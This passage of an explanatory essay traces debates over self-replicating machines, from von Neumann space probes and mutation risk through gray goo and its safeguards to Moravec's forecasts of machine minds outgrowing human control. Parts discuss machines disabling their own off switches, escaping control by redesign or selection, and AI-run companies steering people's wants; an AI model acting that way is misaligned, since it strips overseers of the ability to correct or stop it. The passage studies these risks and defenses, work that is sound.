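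## Would self-copying space probes mutate? The dispute between Tipler and Sagan

Scientists were already arguing about machines much like the alien ship in Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* when the novel appeared in 1983. The ship spreads self-copying factories from planet to planet. The physicist Frank Tipler had cited the possibility of such machines to argue that humanity is the galaxy's only technological civilization. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied that no sensible civilization would build them, partly because they might mutate.

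The dispute concerns the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them onward. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle trace informal versions of the idea to three writers other than Tipler in 1978 and 1979, though Tipler often gets credit for it. Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (1980) was the first detailed engineering study. His probe carries a seed factory of about 443 tons, which spends 500 years enlarging itself so that it can build new probes.

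### An argument from an empty solar system

Tipler's paper *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980) argues roughly as follows:

1. A civilization advanced enough to travel between stars could also build a von Neumann probe.
2. It would build one, because this is the cheapest way to explore the galaxy or contact others.
3. Each probe would fly to a star, build several copies from its asteroids and comets, and send them to other stars. The probes would reach every star in about 300 million years.
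4. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so if civilizations like ours were common, many would have had billions of years to do this.
5. There are no such probes in the solar system.
6. Therefore no such civilization has ever existed in the galaxy.

Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), an article on the debate's history, quotes Tipler's argument for the second step, which is that the builders pay for only a few probes and the rest follow "with no further expense to the original species".

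Tipler estimated the cost of a probe in Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, an exchange of letters from March 1982. He assumed a payload of 1,000 tons and a speed of 30 kilometers per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. With ordinary rockets, a probe launched from the outer solar system would weigh ten million tons, nearly all of it fuel. He priced the fuel as gasoline and put the cost at 3 to 30 billion dollars, depending on the launch site. A series of nuclear explosions could push a probe to a tenth of the speed of light for about 100 trillion dollars, a cost he expected to fall to 100 billion within 400 years.

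His figure of 300 million years is too short for the slower speed. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a probe moving at 30 kilometers per second would need a billion years to cross it, even without stopping. Crossing in 300 million years would require about 100 kilometers per second. The argument still holds, because a billion years is less than a tenth of the galaxy's age.

The radio astronomer Frank Drake doubted that anyone would pay for results 100,000 years away. A faster probe might report within a century, but he calculated that launching it would take as much energy as the United States produced in a hundred years. Tipler answered that the energy would come from fusion fuel, not from power stations on Earth. He had a better reply to doubts about motives, arguing that one civilization willing to pay would be enough. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin called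 this the principle of non-exclusiveness, meaning that an explanation based on how aliens behave fails unless all of them behave that way.

The fifth step is also open to doubt. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, sides with Tipler but admits that nobody has mapped the solar system in enough detail to rule out hidden probes.

### Why a prudent civilization might refuse

Tipler wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that, by both his calculations and Sagan's, the probes would fill the galaxy in less than a billion years. In *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), Sagan and Newman argued that Tipler had underestimated how fast the probes would multiply, and that if nothing limited their copying, they should already be consuming most of the galaxy's mass.

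It takes surprisingly few generations to reach that point. If a 1,000-ton probe and its descendants double in number 117 times, they will weigh as much as a hundred billion Suns. At 500 years per doubling, this would take less than 60,000 years. Travel time would soon slow this growth, however, because even light needs 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

Sagan and Newman took the fact that the galaxy is still made of stars and gas as evidence that civilizations are too prudent to build self-copying probes, not that civilizations are absent. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) describes two dangers that Sagan and Newman thought would deter a builder. Mutated probes might destroy their makers' home world, or they might escape every limit on their reproduction and spread like a cancer, turning all the matter in the galaxy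 into probes. According to an earlier article on Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman believed such machines were too much like viruses for anyone to build. They also expected civilizations to destroy any probes they found.

This argument does not require mutation to be common, since a cautious builder would refuse even a small chance of losing everything. But every builder would have to be cautious, and Ellery lists several reasons to launch probes anyway, including scouting for later settlers and insurance against a disaster at home. If one reckless civilization in ten billion years had ignored the danger, the others would have had to hunt down its probes before they spread. Any machines sent to hunt them would need to multiply about as fast as the probes, so they would pose the same danger.

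The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had already raised the problem of mutation in the Physics Today letters. He wrote that "no template can assure certain fidelity in reproduction" and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the machines. The altered machines might compete with their makers for raw materials, or return to destroy them. Benford expected a wise society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs, or roughly a thousand light years. The galaxy could then hold thousands of civilizations whose probes never met.

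Tipler had conceded in 1980 that probes might mutate. According to Wiley, Tipler answered that engineers, unlike natural evolution, can plan ahead and design a machine so that a faulty copy will not work. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a number calculated from all the data in the plan, might be enough. A new probe would repeat the calculation before starting up and shut down for good if its result differed from the stored number.

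### A thousand altered copies

Nobody knows how often a probe's plan would change, but an example shows which quantities matter. Suppose the plan is 10¹² bits long, the chance of an uncorrected error is 10⁻²⁰ per bit, and the probes make 10¹¹ copies, about one for each star in the galaxy.

- The chance that a given copy contains a new error is 10¹² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million.
- The expected number of copies with a new error is 10⁻⁸ × 10¹¹ = 1,000.

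Those thousand would pass their errors on. If the probes started near the center of the galaxy and traveled ten light years at a time, the average probe would be about 3,300 generations from the first one. If altered probes multiplied as well as the others, about 3.3 million would carry an error, which is still only one probe in 30,000.

Most altered probes would do worse. If 99 in 100 changes are fatal, as in the example of Hogan's robots, only ten of the thousand errors would leave a working probe. Many of those ten would have no effect on copying, so natural selection would not spread them.

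A probe that works better than its parent may still find no empty stars nearby. Probes that follow the rule against building where another probe has settled stop copying themselves once every nearby star has one. A variant could gain by reaching empty stars sooner or by ignoring the rule. Losing the rule is the more dangerous change, and damage can more easily disable the rule than improve the engine.

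The risk therefore depends on how much of the plan the rule relies on. If the rule and the programs for recognizing other probes take up a billion bits, about one error in a thousand will fall there, or about one case in the galaxy. If engineers could fit everything essential into a thousand bits, the chance of even one such case would be one in a million. A single case could still be dangerous, because the probe would multiply.

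Redundancy changes these figures far more than careful copying does. Suppose each probe carries several copies of its plan, compares them bit by bit and uses the majority value. With three copies, a wrong bit gets through only if at least two copies have an error in the same place. If the chance that a given bit is wrong in one copy is *p*, the chance of a wrong majority is about 3*p*² with three copies and 10*p*³ with five. A *p* of 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ gives the error rate in the example.

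| Copies of the plan in each probe | Chance of a wrong bit after the vote | Probes with a new error, out of 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | All of them, with about 58 errors each |
| 3 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.0000002 |

With five copies of the plan, the chance that at least one probe in the galaxy would have a new error is about one in five million. Three other correspondents in Physics Today, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, had objected that infallible copying would take infinite energy. This does little to support their case, because two extra copies of the plan cut errors by a factor of about five billion without making copying infallible.

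The table assumes that errors in different copies are independent, but Hogan's supernova hits every program on the ship at once, and a defect in the vote-counting circuit could spoil all five copies. Redundancy also preserves any mistake in the original plan.

Wiley compares the copying of probes to the division of human cells. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many as the copies needed to fill the galaxy, and many people never get cancer. He concludes that a galaxy of probes would have about 1/100,000 of one person's cancer risk, even if engineers did no better than nature. The comparison is rougher than he suggests. A plan of 10¹² bits is more than a hundred times as long as the human genome, so it has more places for errors. Unlike a tumor, which dies with its host, a runaway probe could also keep multiplying as long as it found material.

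Wiley also argues that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a person and would notice if its offspring were dangerous. He writes that if a runaway cancer is hard to imagine among wise human explorers, it should be just as hard to imagine among probes. Elsewhere in the paper, however, he calls it absurd to expect colonies to keep the same attitude to expansion forever, because societies and their values change. Probes with humanlike minds might change their aims in the same way, even if they copied themselves perfectly.

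### Limits on the number of generations

Ellery thinks the probes would have too little time to evolve. He assumes that every probe keeps building two more in each generation, which would produce 424 billion probes after 24 generations, enough for every star in the galaxy. But he also assumes trips of about ten light years, so 24 generations would cover only about 240 light years. To cross the galaxy in steps of that length, a line of probes would need about 10,000 generations.

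The same problem affects his proposal for limiting the number of generations. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes it as a cap borrowed from biology. Most human cells can divide only a certain number of times, and a probe could likewise carry a counter that drops by one with each generation and prevents copying at zero.

If each probe built two others, a cap of 40 generations would limit one probe's descendants to about two trillion, with a combined mass less than 1% that of Ceres, the largest asteroid. But they would get no farther than 400 light years. A cap of 10,000 generations would let them cross the galaxy but would not prevent runaway growth, which would use up the stars after only 117 doublings. A cap therefore suits Benford's local probes much better than Tipler's. It would also favor probes that broke it, since a probe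 whose counter stuck would go on leaving descendants after all the others had stopped.

Ellery would also keep the probes' programs in read-only memory so that the probes could not escape control by learning. But he suggests that their makers could still redesign them by broadcasting improved plans for them to install. A faulty update could change every probe that received it, and error correction would then preserve the fault when the probes copied themselves.

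### Errors that leave the plan intact

A von Neumann probe can deteriorate even if its plan never changes. In von Neumann's machine, a bent drill doesn't alter the tape that holds the plan, but the machine may have to use that drill to make parts for its offspring's drill. If those parts come out slightly wrong, the next drill will be less accurate too.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, takes the problem of accumulating copying errors from cell biology. Cells build proteins with ribosomes, which are partly protein, so ribosomes make parts for other ribosomes. If ribosomes are accurate enough, as they normally are in living cells, their error rate settles at a steady level. Below a critical accuracy, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe.

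In Kowald's model, a probe's working condition after *n* generations is S = *q*ⁿ, where *q* is the share of function that each copy keeps. Building the next probe takes time T = *k*/(S − S_d), where *k* sets the overall speed and S_d is the condition below which building stops. He assumes that each copy loses 5% of its function, that building stops at 10%, and that the first replication takes 500 years. He also assumes that the stars are five light years apart and that the probes travel at a hundredth of the speed of light.

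The decline hardly shows at first, and the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years. The next 100 light years take 114,000 years, because worn factories work more slowly. By the fortieth generation, building a probe takes about 15,000 years. The line dies out after about 45 generations, no more than 225 light years from home.

The result depends heavily on the 5% loss, which Kowald chose only as an illustration. With a 1% loss the limit would be about 1,150 light years, and with a 0.01% loss it would be 115,000 light years, enough to cross the galaxy.

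Kowald agrees that engineers could build probes that avoid the catastrophe, but he thinks they would not want to. Strict quality control takes time and extra machinery, and people care most about results they will live to see. Even aliens who live for a few thousand years would gain little from a probe that still works after 10,000 generations, so the best design for them copies itself quickly and eventually wears out. Many builders might plausibly choose this design, but as an explanation for the absence of probes everywhere, the argument has the same weakness as Sagan and Newman's appeal to prudence, because one civilization that wanted a durable probe would be an exception.

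He also leaves out natural selection, because he models all probes in a generation as being in the same condition. In practice, some copies would be better than average, build faster and reach new stars first. If a few designs also kept their accuracy longer, they would make up a growing share of the probes at the frontier.

Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can prevent the catastrophe, and *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also relies on the integrity of the probes' genetic information. Neither reply answers Kowald's argument, because he says explicitly that the decline happens without any change to the bits. The 2025 paper adds that probes will keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail. That is true, but in Kowald's model replication slows with every generation until it stops.

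A better answer is that machines can make parts more accurate than their own. Machinists can make a flat surface without a flat plate to copy, by rubbing three rough plates against one another in turn. A probe could also check its measurements against the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star.

### Probes that prey on probes

Probes would be an excellent source of refined metal for other probes, as Anderson's sea rafts were for one another in "Epilogue". The Nadjs argued in Physics Today that sooner or later some probes would lose the ability to recognize their own kind and start to eat them. In their view, the absence of probes near Earth therefore doesn't show that nobody ever launched any. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand similarly suggested in 2005 that predatory probes might slow or even stop the spread of the others.

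Wiley points out that predators have to catch their prey, but explorers at the frontier are always moving outward at full speed, and predators have to stop and build copies too. If a predator arises east of the home star, it can never overtake the explorers heading west. It might prevent them from reaching a region behind it, which Wiley calls a predator shadow. Only predators arising on all sides could enclose the explorers, and even then explorers from other civilizations might fill the gaps. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) also concludes that predators with the same top speed would struggle to catch their prey.

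The chase matters less once explorers have settled. Duncan Forgan's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) models this stage with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists apply to animals such as foxes and rabbits. In these equations, prey multiply until resources run short, and predators multiply by eating prey and die out without them. Forgan applied the equations to probes moving through a network of stars.

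An example with invented numbers shows why predators tend to leave some prey alive. Suppose a star system has enough material for 1,000 explorers, and a predator lasts 10,000 years. Each year it has a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular explorer, and it builds one new predator from each catch. With 1,000 explorers around, a predator builds ten others on average in its lifetime, so predators multiply rapidly. When only 100 explorers remain, it builds just one, and the number of predators stops increasing. A visitor could still find the remaining explorers.

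In Forgan's simulations, the populations of predator and prey probes sometimes rose and fell in cycles and sometimes settled at fixed levels, depending on birth rates, death rates, resources and movement between stars. Large numbers of prey survived throughout the galaxy, so he judged predation "weak at best" as an explanation for the absence of probes. The equations are less reliable if each star has only one or two prey, since a predator could then eat them all and starve, though new prey could arrive from neighboring stars.

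*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) looks more closely at how a predator might arise. A probe could treat any machine similar enough to itself as its own kind, so that a small mutation would not turn parent and offspring into enemies. But if the programs for recognizing probes and finding food are linked, one error could affect both, and the mutant might eat only the original type. The paper also considers a code that would disable mutants. Even if a mutation weakened the code's effect, the code might still raise the mutant's death rate. The paper concludes, as Forgan did, that mutated probes cannot explain why no probes are here.

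### Berserkers and competing designs

A probe can be dangerous without mutating. In the Berserker stories, which the American writer Fred Saberhagen began publishing in 1963, ancient war machines roam the galaxy and destroy all life they find. The warships do not copy themselves, but automated shipyards build more of them, so the system as a whole reproduces, as Butler thought a society of machines could.

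Brin included the idea in *The Great Silence* (1983), his survey of explanations for the lack of alien visitors and signals. A reader of Centauri Dreams quotes his summary, in which other civilizations are missing because "all were killed shortly after discovering radio". One paranoid species could have caused this on purpose, but mutation could also make a useful machine deadly. If a probe that prepares planets for settlers lost its check for existing inhabitants, it would kill them while doing its ordinary work.

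Earth's survival is only weak evidence against Berserkers. Regular radio broadcasts began around 1920. If a Berserker travels at a tenth of the speed of light, one that is *r* light years away will detect the broadcasts after *r* years and arrive 10*r* years later. By 2026, only those within about ten light years could have reached Earth. But if Berserkers had spread as thoroughly as Tipler's probes, one would already be in the solar system and would not have needed a century to respond. The explanation therefore works only if Berserkers are common enough to catch every civilization but rare enough that none has reached Earth yet.

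Brin's short story "Lungfish" suggests a different source of variety. Several species launch self-copying probes, which have different missions and compete for the same raw materials. These probes could satisfy Lewontin's conditions without any copying errors, because their designs would differ from the start, each would pass on its own design, and some would multiply faster than others. Wiley estimates that if civilizations are as common as optimists believe, between a hundred and a hundred billion probes should have reached the solar system. Many would come from different makers. Error correction would preserve each design, but it would not stop the fastest or most aggressive one from displacing the others.

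## Gray goo and the case that engineered replicators need not evolve

Long before Tipler argued that engineers could keep space probes from mutating, the mathematician Edward Moore gave similar advice about machines on Earth. In *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), a Scientific American article, he proposed a self-copying factory on a seashore that would run on sunlight. It would take nitrogen from the air, magnesium from the sea and silicon from the sand, turn them into wires, gears and pipes, and assemble these into another factory. People would harvest the machines for their materials, as they harvest cotton or mahogany. Freitas and Merkle think Anderson's sea rafts in "Epilogue" derive from this article.

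Moore thought five to ten years and 50 to 70 million dollars might be enough to develop the first machine. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that he wanted the number of machines to double faster than money does at compound interest. He also advised against giving the machine any ability to evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics".

Moore suggested that his self-replicating machines might migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could conveniently collect them. Suppose a million machines double in number every year and people harvest half of them, so that a million remain after each harvest. The harvest takes only machines that migrate as their owners intended. If a copying error produces one machine that never migrates, its line doubles every year without loss and passes a million after twenty years.

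### Control in NASA's lunar factory study

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the team's chapter on the project, proposes two main controls. The plan could include an order to stop after a set number of copies, as Ellery later suggested for probes. People on Earth could also send a signal to cut the factory's power. The team expected cutting the power to be fairly easy because a factory has a central power supply, whereas every cell in an organism produces its own energy.

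The team was less sure about machines weighing between 100 and 10,000 kilograms, which might become too numerous to control one by one. It suggested making them infertile when they became crowded, or building predator machines to dismantle them. Suppose a machine needs a year to copy itself and a predator can dismantle one machine a day. One predator can then offset the growth of a population of 365. If people wait until there are a million machines, they will need about 2,740 predators just to stop the increase.

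A company could sell "mule" factories that lacked some program or process needed for copying, but the team expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would let customers restore the factories' ability to copy themselves. The team doubted that any government or company could hold back the technology for long once it was on sale.

The machines themselves might also undo the controls. The team asked how simple a machine could be and still find and disable its own off switch, and concluded that it would probably need to be able to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own hardware. The team did not know whether these four abilities would be enough.

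Such a machine would escape control by directed redesign, but the chapter also describes escape by natural selection. If one machine neglected all its other work to copy itself, its offspring might soon dominate the population, like the greedy robots in Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker*. Machines that helped their own kind and dismantled strangers would spread too, even if no one had programmed that behavior. Others could then gain repairs and energy by imitating the signals of kinship, and their victims would benefit from learning to detect the fraud.

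### A bottle of replicators

*Engines of Creation* (1986), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, describes assemblers, machines the size of bacteria rather than factories, which would build things by putting molecules in place one at a time. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, Drexler estimates that a self-copying assembler would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but allows a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

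Drexler then imagines one of these replicators in a bottle of chemicals. If it is mostly carbon, it weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the numbers grow as follows.

| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 20 hours | 72 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 94 tons |
| 30 hours | 108 | 3.2 × 10³² | 6.5 trillion tons, more than all life on Earth |
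| 40 hours | 144 | 2.2 × 10⁴³ | About 75 Earths |

Drexler pointed out that the bottle would run dry long before then. Replicators that could feed on living things would have much more material, and they could consume the living world to make more of themselves. Drexler called this disaster gray goo. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes his warning that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could reduce the biosphere to dust within days. The replicators need not be gray or gooey. Drexler chose the name to suggest that they might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass", even if they were superior in an evolutionary sense.

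The replicators don't have to evolve in this scenario. Somebody has to design a machine that can operate outdoors and digest almost anything, and then release it, by accident or on purpose. The replicators would also have little time to evolve. By Freitas's figures, the smallest plausible replicator would need about 109 doublings to use up the carbon in all living things. By then, a variant that started as one in a million and had a 10% advantage would make up only about 3% of the population.

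Novelists were more interested in replicators that evolve. Swarms of tiny robots do so in Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002), which University of Toronto Magazine cites as a use of Drexler's idea.

### How a designer could prevent evolution

Hogan's robots showed how easily a random change can ruin an engineered plan. This fragility is useful to an engineer who wants a replicator to stay the same. A slightly altered gear may jam the whole machine, whereas a protein with a small change often still works, a little better or worse than before.

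This protection is uneven, however, because errors remove parts more easily than they add them, and a replicator may work well without its counter or off switch. Leaving out an ability is therefore safer than adding a safeguard. A replicator that cannot digest wood would need new tools and new programs to do so, and most of these would be useless until the rest were in place.

Engineers can also make the plan itself intolerant of change by encrypting it:

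1. The engineer scrambles the finished plan with a cipher that mixes every bit with all the others, and stores only the scrambled version in the machine.
2. When the machine reproduces, its copier duplicates the scrambled plan mark for mark, as in von Neumann's design.
3. A decoder unscrambles the plan for the builder, which constructs the offspring.
4. Suppose the copier gets one bit wrong. The offspring works, because its parent built it from an intact plan, but the plan it carries is faulty.
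5. When the offspring tries to reproduce, about half the bits of its unscrambled plan come out wrong. It builds junk, and the line ends.

A replicator's plan can be encrypted so that one wrong bit scrambles the whole plan when the machine decrypts it. In a plan of ten million bits, about five million would then be wrong. Natural selection needs offspring that differ a little from their parents and still reproduce, and this kind of encryption eliminates them. Guidelines from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, recommend encryption for this reason. The choice of cipher matters because many common ciphers work on blocks of 128 bits, and an error might ruin only one block.

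Encryption has an advantage over the checksum that Wiley suggested for space probes. If the device that verifies the checksum breaks and approves everything, the machine keeps working and later errors get through. A working decoder is harder to lose, because the machine cannot read its plan without one. An error after decoding may alter one offspring's body, but the offspring still receives the original encrypted plan, so it does not pass the change on. Encryption would not stop Dneprov's crabs from evolving, because they copy one another's bodies and have no plan to encrypt.

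A replicator can also depend on its owners for something it needs. Freitas and Merkle describe two such arrangements, which they believe leave almost no chance of replication outside a controlled, artificial setting.

In the "vitamin architecture", the replicator needs a material or part that it can neither make nor find. If every machine contains a special chip and the owners supply a million chips, there can never be more than a million machines. Some might take chips from others, as Dneprov's crabs take metal, but the total could not grow. This works only if the replicators cannot get the missing item elsewhere. In Crichton's *Jurassic Park* (1990), engineers breed dinosaurs that cannot make the nutrient lysine, but the animals that escape get it from plants.

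In the "broadcast architecture", the replicator carries no plan. A central computer sends it instructions, and it stops when the instructions stop. In von Neumann's terms, the tape is kept outside the machine. If one replicator misreads an instruction and builds a crooked arm, the next replicator still receives the original instruction, so the mistake is not in any plan that offspring could inherit. The central computer is the weak point, because a mistake there affects every machine that receives its instructions.

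### Missing safeguards, large numbers and useful change

These protections work only if somebody builds them in. A careless manufacturer might omit them to save money, and an attacker would omit them deliberately. But omitting encryption does not enable a machine to live outdoors. Freitas argues that a replicator able to eat the biosphere would take a long and purposeful effort to develop, and is highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. That is a good reason to worry less about carelessness, but not about attackers, who might make the effort.

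The sheer number of replicators is another difficulty. A kilogram of Freitas's smallest replicators would contain about 590 million billion machines, roughly six million times the number of copies Tipler's probes would need to make to fill the galaxy. Error rates acceptable for the probes might therefore be far too high for the replicators. How much this matters depends on how many changes a replicator would need to escape its limits. Suppose each of these changes occurs in one copy in a billion, and a single machine multiplies until there is a kilogram of them.

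| Changes needed | Copies in which all of them occur at once | Machines that have them all, if changes can accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 million | 17 billion |
| 2 | 0.6 | 520 |
| 3 | 0.0000000006 | 0.00002 |

The last column assumes that the early changes are harmless, so machines pass them on until the rest occur. Encryption prevents this because the first change makes a machine's offspring sterile. An engineer can thus compensate for enormous numbers of machines by making escape depend on several changes, provided that no single fault can cause them all.

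A harder objection is that people may want replicators that adapt. The NASA team expected its factories to build offspring that differed from themselves when the surroundings differed, and expected the plan to grow longer with each generation. It also suggested letting populations of machines evolve in remote parts of space so biologists could watch. Freitas names deliberate experiments with artificial life as one way dangerous replicators might arise.

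Engineers can get much of the benefit of evolution by testing variants in a simulation or a sealed laboratory, choosing the best and encrypting its plan before releasing any copies. People then direct how the machines adapt and decide which designs spread. This would suit a factory on the Moon, which can exchange messages with Earth in under three seconds. A probe ten light years away would wait twenty years for a new design. Designers would be most tempted to give up the protection in an arms race, because a weapon might not be able to wait even a day if the enemy's weapons were adapting on the spot.

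### How fast gray goo could spread

Freitas published his analysis in April 2000, soon after the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay had made such dangers widely known. He estimates that the simplest replicator might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed it down, its descendants would use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours. But several things would slow it down:

- **Distance.** Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would take about a month to reach the whole world. An attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to six hours.
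- **Materials.** Existing designs for such machines contain much more sulfur than living things do. Waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.
- **Heat.** Building a kilogram of replicators would probably release about 100 megajoules. To avoid warming the Earth by more than about 4°C, they would have to spread their work over some 20 months. Even if they heated the planet to the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone would take about twelve days.

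The limit on heat is the most important of these because an attacker cannot avoid it by choosing more sites. To keep the Earth's average temperature below about 27°C, the replicators would have to start slowing down when they had converted only 0.001% of all living matter. Freitas assumes that climatologists would notice at once when the temperature had risen by about 4°C. They can measure much smaller changes in the global average, so they might notice sooner, but they would still have to identify the cause.

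Freitas's figures are less reassuring for "gray dust", replicators that float in the air and use sunlight to build copies of themselves from its carbon dioxide. In his example, they take nearly two days to block 1% of the sunlight, and only another three and a half hours to block almost all of it. He thinks better dust monitors might detect them at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass. At the same growth rate, that would give about 14 hours' warning.

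Freitas proposes a defense fleet of non-replicating robots that carry a very fine net through the air. A million sites would each release 88 kilograms of them, and one sweep of the atmosphere would take about a day. The dust might darken the sky before the sweep ended, but by then it would be shading itself and could no longer multiply exponentially. He concludes that all the scenarios he examined allow early detection, but this one allows a timely response only if the monitors and the fleet are already in place.

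A deliberate attack could be harder to stop. The replicators might multiply quietly at first, then stop copying and turn to destruction. Defenders have the advantage while the replicators are multiplying, because taking a machine apart is usually easier than building one. Once the destruction starts, defenders must rely mainly on what they prepared beforehand. Freitas therefore calls for constant surveillance.

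### Factories instead of free-living replicators

Replicators seemed necessary because a single assembler is so slow. At a million atoms per second, it would take 1.6 trillion years to build one kilogram of carbon. Useful output requires an enormous number of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them was to let them multiply. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argue that the assemblers can sit in fixed positions inside a factory and do not need to operate independently.

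Drexler had designed such a factory in 1992. In Freitas and Merkle's description, small organic molecules enter at one end, and progressively larger machines assemble them into progressively larger components over ten stages. The factory makes objects weighing about a kilogram in a cycle of about an hour.

A factory of this kind may still be a replicator. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, describes one made of many small fabricators and concludes that it should be able to duplicate itself. But people would have to supply every copy with feedstock and power. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, argue that a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control would avoid the danger of tiny manufacturing systems running amok. Phoenix and Drexler add that it would not need to move, use natural resources or mutate in small steps.

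A factory is also a better tool than a free-living replicator, which has to carry its own plan and means of finding food. Thousands of assemblers in a factory can share one computer and one supply line. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, calls systems without self-replication simpler and more efficient. Commercial pressure would then work against gray goo, because a manufacturer would have no reason to pay for abilities that make the product worse. Factory designs could still compete for customers, as cars do in Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, but buyers would select among them.

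Someone might still deliberately use a factory to build a replicator that can operate outside it. Phoenix and Drexler accept this possibility, but think it would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. They want governments to prohibit such machines, but consider other new weapons more urgent because these would be easier to make and more attractive to armies.

The publisher's press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), presented the paper as an admission by Drexler that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. Drexler still thought runaway replicators were possible, and the release quotes him as saying that the laws of physics allow them. But he objected to the attention they received. He wrote that talk of gray goo had hampered rational debate and distracted people from serious questions, including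 strategic competition between countries. The same year, he told the journal Nature that he wished he had never used the term.

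## Competition among machine minds: Hans Moravec's forecasts

Moore's and Drexler's safeguards depend on people to design the machines and decide which designs to copy. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to take over both jobs by the middle of the twenty-first century. In *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) and *Robot* (Moravec, 1999), he forecast that machine minds would outgrow human control and compete with one another, and argued that people should welcome them as heirs.

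### From lizard to human in forty years

Moravec based his dates on a comparison between the human retina, which detects edges and movement, and robot vision programs that do similar work. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), he estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match a retina and ten trillion to match a whole brain. Computers had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, so he concluded that hardware equal to a human brain would exist in less than fifty years.

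Moravec expected the hardest part of the software to come from robotics. He had spent most of the 1970s on a robot that, by 1979, needed five hours to travel 90 feet and reached its goal three times in four. Other programs could already solve calculus problems. He reasoned that animals had evolved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old and people are still bad at it. He therefore expected robots to acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did.

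| Period | Comparable animal | What the robots can newly do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Lizard | Find their way around and handle ordinary objects, though they repeat their mistakes |
| 2010–2020 | Mouse | Learn from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | Monkey | Rehearse a task in simulation before trying it |
| 2030–2040 | Human | Reason about the simulation and understand language |

Each generation of robots does with its own computers what factory supercomputers did for the previous generation. For example, supercomputers train the first robots, while the second generation can train itself. A fourth-generation robot could turn a request such as "make a smarter robot" into a detailed program, and so design its own successor.

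In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec (1998) recalled how his forecasts had changed. In 1978 he thought that a crash program linking millions of microprocessors might produce a humanlike machine in ten years. In 1988 he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that level by about 2028, and in 1998 he expected a $1,000 computer to do so by about 2038. He added that his latest schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

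Computing hardware improved faster than Moravec forecast. In 2017 a graphics card costing about $700 could do more than ten trillion simple calculations per second. Small robot vacuum cleaners also went on sale before his date of 2005, but the multipurpose home robot he expected by 2010 is late, and few homes have one in late 2026. AI has advanced much further in reasoning than in housework. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they learned mostly from text, without first acquiring the abilities of a lizard. They also write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the research, so machines are already helping to design their successors.

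### Companies without people

Moravec thought this succession would happen without anyone having to plan it. A business that cleans its offices every night will buy a robot once the robot costs less than a cleaner, and its rivals will have to follow or charge more. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile of Moravec for Wired, describes how automation then spreads through a company, from the assembly line to bookkeeping, product design and finally management. Moravec told Platt that by about 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

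The companies would then run short of customers. Robots do not spend wages on restaurants or films, so money would pile up in the automated industries, and warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Moravec proposed taxing the companies and paying the money out as pensions, lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. A summary of *Robot* in *The Futurist* (1999) mentions the drawback that people might live like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

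While people still have money and votes, they select which machines spread. Companies vary in what they offer, and those that fail to please customers close because they cannot pay their taxes. This resembles the car market in Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, except that machines now do the engineering and study the customers. Moravec expects companies to build ever more accurate models of human psychology and to steer people with subtle cues, as adults redirect toddlers. A company could then survive by changing what people want, which would weaken people's control over which machines spread.

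### Why Moravec calls the robots children

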